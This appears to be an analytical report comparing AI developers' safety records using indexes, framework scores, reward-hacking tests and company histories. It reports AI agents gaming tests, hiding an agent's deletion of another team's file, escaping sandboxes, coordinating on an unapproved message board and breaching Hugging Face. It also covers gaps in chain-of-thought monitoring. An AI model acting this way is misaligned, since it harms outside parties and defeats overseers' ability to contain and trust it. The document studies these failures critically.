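| Risk assessment | 0.32 | C+ |
| Existential safety | 0.14 | D+ |

Age is most closely related to grades for governance, which covers legal structure and whistleblowing, and least related to grades for existential safety, which covers planning for the dangers of superhuman AI. This roughly fits the argument from newness, since those dangers are new to every company. But the differences between the correlations are small and rest on a few low grades. The correlations for governance and risk assessment differ largely because Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance and an F for risk assessment, while xAI got the reverse. The low correlation for existential safety is also partly an artifact,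 because six of the nine companies got an F.

Governance practices further weaken the case that young AI companies systematically underinvest in safety. Large companies routinely write whistleblower policies, but Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that have published theirs. Meta and Google DeepMind, which are older, disclosed some details in the survey or published related policies. Meta's policy is reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that stops a former employee from criticizing it.

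Older companies have also been linked to many harms. The reviewers cited a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. Google and OpenAI face lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to users' deaths.

### How far to trust the index

The Institute is an advocacy group whose president wants to require government approval of AI models before release. One of its indicators gives credit to companies that endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That is a political position rather than a safety practice. Some reviewers also have strong views. On the Institute's website, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calls the companies' "lack of progress towards credible AI Safety plans" scandalous.

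A severe panel would lower every company's grade without changing the ranking. The ranking would change only if the reviewers graded some companies more leniently than others, perhaps because those companies talk about AI risk the way the reviewers do. This could help Anthropic. Outsiders can't check whether this happened because the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

A bigger problem is that the index rewards disclosure. Information sharing is one of the six domains and accounts for ten of the 37 indicators, including whether the company answered the survey. Averaging the grades for the other five domains changes the ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But those domains also rely on what companies publish, and the Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It didn't grade how well companies protect their models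 from theft, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on this.

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with the score, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Companies may score badly because they don't answer, or they may not answer because they have little to report. None of the three companies founded in 2023 answered, so the apparent effect of a company's age on its score could partly be due to not answering.

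xAI's case shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. It answered the previous surveys but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. The reviewers also had reasons for the low grade apart from the survey, including reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children on a large scale. xAI's merger into SpaceX in February 2026, between the two editions, gave it an older and richer parent but didn't raise its grade.

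Meta, by contrast, rose from sixth place to fourth, an improvement that its age can't explain either. The reviewers noticed that it had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership in its AI work.

The index was also out of date within weeks. OpenAI had the best score for risk assessment because it tested its models for a wide range of dangers and used many outside testers. Then, in July, one of its tests led to the breach of Hugging Face. Broad testing is a good sign of effort, but the score didn't cover how safely OpenAI ran the tests.

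### What the companies' safety frameworks promise

Another way to compare developers is to read what they have promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave credit only for what was written in each framework, and less for "may" than for "will". The twelve include several companies outside the index, among them the Emirati company G42, the Korean internet company Naver, and two startups, Cohere and Magic.

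| Company | Founded | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 2018 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 2004 | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 1975 | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 1994 | 18% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 1993 | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 2023 | 16% | 16% |
| Magic | 2022 | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 1999 | 10% | 18% |
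| Cohere | 2019 | 8% | 7% |

The rank correlation between age and overall score is −0.01, so older companies' frameworks are no better than younger ones'. This list is more useful than the index for separating the effect of age from other factors, because it includes four companies founded before 2000. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its framework, but excluding G42 only changes the correlation to 0.03.

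The correlation between age and the governance score is slightly higher, at 0.21, but still far from significant. Some older companies seem to have borrowed from their existing routines. Amazon scored highest on keeping models secure (74%), with almost three pages on measures such as encryption, followed by Microsoft with 49%. xAI got 0% because it said only that it had appropriate standards. Microsoft also scored highest on internal audit and on naming the executives responsible for each risk.

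But many older companies didn't apply their existing routines to AI. Naver also scored 0% for keeping models secure, and Meta scored 10%. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA all scored 0% on internal audit, although large listed companies normally have internal auditors. Anthropic was the only company to describe in any detail an executive whose job is to oversee AI risk.

This suggests that companies have a choice. A framework that combined the best provisions from the twelve existing frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest for governance, where such a framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because good governance practices already exist in banking and nuclear power, but AI companies haven't adopted them. Neither inexperience nor the difficulty of the science seems to excuse Google DeepMind's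 score of 12%.

A company can score well on these criteria by writing a good framework and still ignore it. NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, with 75%, because its framework describes regular safety drills and habits built into engineers' daily work. xAI scored 50%, while eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. On a related criterion, whether leaders commit themselves to managing risk, xAI scored 50%, compared with 10% for Google DeepMind and Meta. Yet the Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

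Judging companies by their promises can also underrate them, because a company with careful staff and cautious lawyers may promise little and do a lot. Google DeepMind scores much better in the index, which also considers research and testing, than it does here.

The two rankings agree on the top two companies, but they aren't fully independent, because the Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to grade safety frameworks. Companies have also revised their frameworks since then. Anthropic, for example, replaced the May 2025 policy that scored 34% and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

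### Which companies published a framework at all

Young companies clearly did worse on one measure, publishing the safety frameworks that AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The twelve companies in the table published theirs. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organization in Abu Dhabi.

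Of the eighteen organizations, all eight founded before 2019 published a framework, compared with four of the ten founded in 2019 or later. If age made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that all six that failed to publish one came from the younger group.

That is stronger evidence than anything in the index, but the eighteen companies don't include IBM and Samsung, which are much older and also signed. If neither published a qualifying framework, eight of the ten older companies would have done so, and a gap at least that large between older and younger companies would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

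Location could also explain much of the difference. Nine of the ten American-owned companies among the eighteen published a framework, compared with three of the eight based elsewhere. Among the American-owned companies, all six older ones and three of the four younger ones did so. Most of the gap therefore comes from young companies in China, Europe and the Gulf, which face different rules and public expectations. Some of them are also much smaller.

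Keeping a promise to publish a framework is weak evidence of good safety practice. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise, so this measure can't count against them, and Cohere kept it with a framework that scored 8%. But outsiders can easily see when a company fails to publish, so the measure suffers less from the detection problem than most.

### How often the companies' AI agents cheat

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what a company chooses to write. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, which is known as "reward hacking". Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and kept the details private so that developers couldn't train on them.

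*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

| Developer | Founded | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
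| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The highest and lowest cheating rates among Google's models differ by almost 55 percentage points, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Neon and Hydrogen, which Gray Swan dates six days apart, have cheating rates that differ by a factor of more than two. A company's age can't explain any of this variation, so the choice of model could easily decide whether an old company looks safer than a young one.

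If we compare only each developer's best result, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are well ahead of xAI, as they are in the index. This makes it less likely that index scores merely reflect good paperwork. The order among the leading three is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for its true rate, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

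The order differs on other tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, a common way to hijack it. On the same test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL from NVIDIA, which is over thirty years old and had the best score for risk culture. On Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, a single attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon about 6% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

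Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them. The tests also measure how models behave, which depends on a company's technical skill as well as how much care it takes. A developer could train its models not to cheat mainly because customers dislike cheating, while neglecting dangers that customers never see.

A low cheating rate can also be very recent. The breach of Hugging Face in July began with OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a test. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scoring system. By December, an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate of the 20. Either OpenAI's training improved greatly in less than five months, or the test misses the kind of cheating that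 large groups of agents do together.

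## What happened to safety commitments as AI companies grew

As AI developers grew, several weakened their written promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Yet in the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work for safety reasons without waiting for rivals to do the same. Because a company's promises and conduct can change in different ways, each company's history has to cover both, along with who had authority over safety and what went wrong.

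Much of this history comes from the companies themselves or from people in dispute with them. The claims in a lawsuit are only allegations, and companies often settle without admitting fault.

### Four developers weaken their promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all committed to pausing development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. By June 2026 all four had weakened or dropped these commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who complained of a "moving goalpost". Some of the new commitments depend on what competitors do.

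In April 2025, OpenAI said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would still keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). If other developers adopted this rule, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them, even if it had made no safety commitments itself.

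A conditional promise can still be reasonable if, as in Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. OpenAI also had a reason unrelated to competition to revise its rules. Most of its policy dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the Institute notes that they wanted well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Neither company offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

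All four companies also reversed their bans on military uses of their AI, and between 2024 and 2026 each began to seek defense partnerships.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, sets two levels of dangerous capability in its April 2025 version. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

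OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group.

### OpenAI's safety staff and their authority

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety teams. In May 2024 it dissolved the team it had promised 20% of its computing power, after both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Kokotajlo later estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI had left the company. In October 2024 OpenAI also dissolved a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for highly capable AI.

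In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays the report and OpenAI's reply that it had "not disbanded" the team. In both accounts, different senior staff now lead the work on biological risks and the work on cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the change may not have reduced the amount of safety work, but it could make it harder for one team to see how different risks combine.

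In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say what the researchers had disclosed.

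Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

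Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three shared. Even if OpenAI was enforcing a genuine confidentiality rule, it may have made other employees more afraid to raise concerns, as the researchers said they feared. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. In November, OpenAI announced the first four, including METR. Its published rules cover how the monitors talk with employees and how disputes are resolved. The dismissals therefore didn't end OpenAI's cooperation with METR, although they may have made it more guarded.

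### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented safety failure at any AI developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company was training several models that it didn't intend to release. Many of the agents being trained were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they could reach a service that installed software packages, and on May 12 one of them used it to leave a note for the others. By May 26 an agent had exploited the same service to send requests to the internet.

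An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a later security incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and the company restarted its hacking tests. By July 8 the agents had built a new board.

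OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents began looking for the answers on other companies' computers. They found exposed Hugging Face passwords on July 10 and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers the next day. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

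A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on July 19, about seven weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says the breach didn't affect its customers' data.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two were involved.

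OpenAI already had a tool that might have stopped the attack. Its monitors check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents staff used, but not these hacking tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had since made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. But leaving dangerous tests unmonitored still looks like underinvestment, since monitoring them would have added only a fraction to their computing cost. OpenAI had evidently judged other work riskier.

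Removing safeguards was partly deliberate, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, attempts to compromise its infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer. A company that wants to measure a model's full abilities therefore needs stronger containment during tests than when customers use the model.

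### OpenAI's later incidents

OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more cases of its agents taking unauthorized actions on the internet. Kahn (2026) reports that some of these cases affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

The incidents involving government websites that OpenAI was reviewing in September seem to have done little damage. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), agents found keys for accessing US Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, also alleged that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI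 had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

All of these incidents happened by July 20. On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced better security, another agent escaped its restrictions. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it sent questions to a public chatbot through a service it could use to look up website addresses. This failure was much smaller than the July breach, and OpenAI halted its most capable models the same day, but it showed that OpenAI's first repairs had been insufficient.

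OpenAI also faces lawsuits over its products. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight US states did so in October. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misrepresented how safe the chatbot was for children. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI's first response was to stop its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it receives. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in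 late August.

Another reason, besides the breach, was that OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Its framework therefore required safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company released the model early that month. OpenAI tightened its safeguards as its framework required, but the rating delayed the release only by weeks.

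OpenAI's new rules also make clear who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By the autumn, the company had built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it (OpenAI's *Control Room*).

These rules still depend on spotting the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some by Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real goals. Outside testers also found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

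The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. During it, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished new version of its main model, because of the researchers' concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorized behavior.

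The same week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a training run's safety before continuing it. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. According to its account of how it manages risk, the company has also required a review since November before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

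OpenAI's leaders also wanted their rivals to slow down. In September Altman told employees that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, doubted that those developers would agree. Safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason for wanting a slowdown, because at the time it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

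### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the third version, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. The new policy relies more on publishing regular reports about risk.

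This seriously weakens the idea that a company founded for safety will keep its founding commitments. Anthropic's founders had themselves concluded that the promise no longer made sense, so no investor had to force the change. They may have been right, but if they would not bind the company to stopping alone, competition must strongly influence even careful companies.

Anthropic kept some limits on military use of its model. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use and lost the contract. The Institute's reviewers still criticized its military work, citing a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When reporters asked Amodei about the company's possible role in such a strike, he said he didn't know how the military had used the model. He argued that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

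### Anthropic's safety staff and their authority

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. By November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety as it grew.

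Amodei has said he spends up to 40% of his time on Anthropic's culture, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. This is the demand on managers' time that Penrose described as a consequence of growth. It also suggests that Anthropic's leaders know its early culture won't survive rapid hiring without deliberate effort.

Some cautious employees have left, including Benton and Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September over what he considered reckless development. On the day Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its aim of showing that a company can build AI carefully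 and succeed commercially.

These critics aren't a representative sample of Anthropic's staff, and a company that hires many people who worry about AI will probably have more resignations over safety than one that hires none.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic's agents have also escaped from their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR found dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that Anthropic said Claude had hacked three companies, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So Anthropic had the same kind of failure as OpenAI despite its founding purpose, although nobody has documented any of its incidents in as much detail as the Hugging Face breach.

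In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. Such an order isn't a finding that the company had been careless. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic had replaced part of its promise to pause with a promise to report, and the new promise is weaker than it looks if the reports are too reassuring. However, Anthropic had given METR internal data to check, and a company that shared nothing would have avoided this criticism.

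### How Anthropic responded

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behavior that might require a pause. But on November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

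Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its stock market listing. At the listing ceremony, Amodei had said that "an obsession with safety" was part of Anthropic from the start (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The delay is evidence that the company was still willing to slow down shortly after taking on new shareholders.

The six-week training delay may not achieve much, though. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. That is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The delay could still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to fix security problems that would be harder to fix after training.

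### xAI

xAI promised the least of the leading American developers and kept only some of it. It published a safety framework, but the Institute's reviewers found nothing in it that connects crossing a danger threshold with a decision about release. They found no meaningful safety team either, and xAI's ranking fell.

xAI's chatbot Grok has caused two major scandals. In July 2025 it posted praise of Hitler on the social network X, and xAI apologized and blamed a software update. Around the end of the year, people used Grok to make sexualized images of women and children. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations in January 2026. xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people only after the public outcry.

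xAI also has a dispute about its operations. The Southern Environmental Law Center alleged in 2025 that it was running as many as 35 gas turbines without permits to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Local officials maintained that temporary turbines didn't need permits in their first year, and in July 2025 they approved 15 turbines. Installing generators first and obtaining permits later resembles the regulatory entrepreneurship that Barry and Pollman describe. Unlike limits on taxi numbers, air pollution permits exist to protect people's health.

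### Character.AI

Character.AI is the clearest case of a young AI company that failed after alleged harm to its users, though it isn't a frontier developer. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021 to let people talk to invented characters. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother sued in October 2024, alleging that the company had designed an addictive product without adequate protection for children. Other families brought similar suits.

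The company added protections for minors after the first lawsuit, and in late 2025 it barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with several families. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. No court ruled on whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion. In early December, a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of that valuation. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' conversations. The bankruptcy looks like an example of the judgment-proof problem, because so little money is left to pay anyone who sues now.

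The case fits the argument against startups better than any other AI company's history. But Google was more than twenty years old when it paid for the technology and rehired the founders, so its experience didn't lead it to avoid the product.

### Google and Meta

Google's treatment of its critics in 2020 and 2021 closely resembles OpenAI's dismissals. It parted with both leaders of its ethical AI team. Timnit Gebru said Google had fired her after a dispute about a research paper, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google then dismissed Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential documents out of the company. As at OpenAI, the company cited the handling of information, while its critics alleged retaliation. Google was over twenty years old at the time, publicly traded and no longer run by its founders.

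Google has also faced accusations that it broke its promises. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual document on safety testing, which it published weeks later. In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing it of violating an international commitment on AI safety. Google said it was honoring its commitments. According to the Institute, it is still unclear which body inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

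In November 2023, before OpenAI dissolved its long-term safety team, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

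*The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (Newton, 2026) reports that Meta also settled with US states in August 2026 over child safety failures on its social networks, after losing a jury verdict on the issue. Meta was 22 years old by then, and it had had many years and enormous profits it could have used to prevent those failures.

### Whether corrections came before or after harm

The next table shows when the main corrections happened and how we know about them.

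| Correction | What prompted it | Timing | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses staff access to a long-running model (by July 2026) | Failures in limited internal use | Before release | Company statement |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (summer 2026) | Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities | After harm to outsiders | Company statement; METR's findings about the breach |
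| OpenAI pauses its most capable models (September 2026) | An agent reached a public chatbot | After an escape, before any confirmed damage | Company statement |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Its researchers' concerns | Before release | Company statement |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November 2026) | No incident | Before training | Company statement |
| xAI restricts Grok's image editing (January 2026) | Sexualized images and public outcry | After harm to outsiders | Press reports and company statements |
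| Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chat (2025) | Deaths and lawsuits | After alleged harm | Allegations, later settled |
| Meta changes its rules for chatbots (2025) | Questions from Reuters | After the rules were in use | Internal document, confirmed by Meta |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that, in the first case, the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to design new tests.

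Only OpenAI and Anthropic made corrections before anyone outside the company had suffered harm. This comparison probably overrates them, because all the evidence for these early corrections comes from their own statements. It may also underrate the other companies, because successful precautions rarely make the news. Google, for example, could have delayed several models without announcing it.

OpenAI described its August measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Astra's abilities partly support this claim, since the framework would have required more safeguards even without the breach. But the late-May warnings had led to no comparable response, so the breach is probably why the company acted so quickly.

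### Which explanations fit these histories

Rapid growth in its models' abilities explains OpenAI's problems in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach better than youth does. The problems closely fit the argument that startups lack settled roles and routines. One team saw the warning signs, the people handling the later incident didn't know what that team had seen, and OpenAI afterward had to clarify who could stop a run. But OpenAI was over ten years old by then, and its routines, designed for weaker models, no longer matched what the agents could do.

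Competition best explains why four developers of such different ages all weakened their promises to pause. The new conditions explicitly mention rivals, and Kaplan gave the same reason for Anthropic's change. Google and Meta, both older companies, have also broken up safety teams, lost critics and corrected problems late. But competition doesn't explain why xAI promised so much less than its rivals, or why Anthropic delayed a model while competing with them.

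That delay is the best evidence that a company founded for safety can be an exception, because no accident had forced it. But it is only one decision, and OpenAI had held back a finished model two months earlier. OpenAI's founders also had safety in mind, so both delays might reflect the companies' origins. A simpler explanation is that by the autumn both companies had seen what their own agents could do and feared a worse accident. That would have given any frontier developer a reason to slow down, whatever its age or founding purpose.

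## Which structures keep safety processes in place

Fear of a worse accident probably helped persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down in late 2026, but fear fades when nothing goes wrong for a while. A fast-growing company will then be tempted to shorten its tests again unless something more permanent holds it back. Other industries have tried many such restraints, and researchers have measured how well a few of them work.

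### Outside inspection

An inspection can reveal hazards that a company has missed and expose it to fines. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) also describe a less obvious effect. Managers can't attend to everything at once, so an inspector who finds serious problems may surprise them into paying more attention to safety in general.

*Safety activities in small businesses* (Sinclair and Cunningham, 2014) analyzed a 2002 telephone survey of 722 US businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Owners or managers reported which of six safety activities they carried out, such as training new employees or checking regularly for hazards. Businesses inspected in the previous five years by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, or its state equivalent averaged 3.4 activities, compared with 2.2 at the rest. Inspections and company size predicted safety activity better than the danger of the industry did.

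But inspectors may visit businesses that already differ from the others, and the owners were reporting on themselves. In a similar 1983 survey, inspections no longer predicted safety activity once the researcher accounted for managers' attitudes and for features such as designated safety staff.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. Random selection avoids the bias that arises when inspected companies already differ from uninspected ones. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012) compares 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%.

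Levine and two colleagues used insurance claims instead of injury logs because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit. They found no sign that inspections harmed the companies. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

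In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), the same three researchers, studied inspections that OSHA had allocated at random. They found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where inspections would help most.

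### How long the effect lasts

In its press release about the Oregon study by Pagell and colleagues, INFORMS says that inspections have only a short-term effect. The release gives no figures for this claim, which conflicts with the California finding that injuries stayed lower for at least five years.

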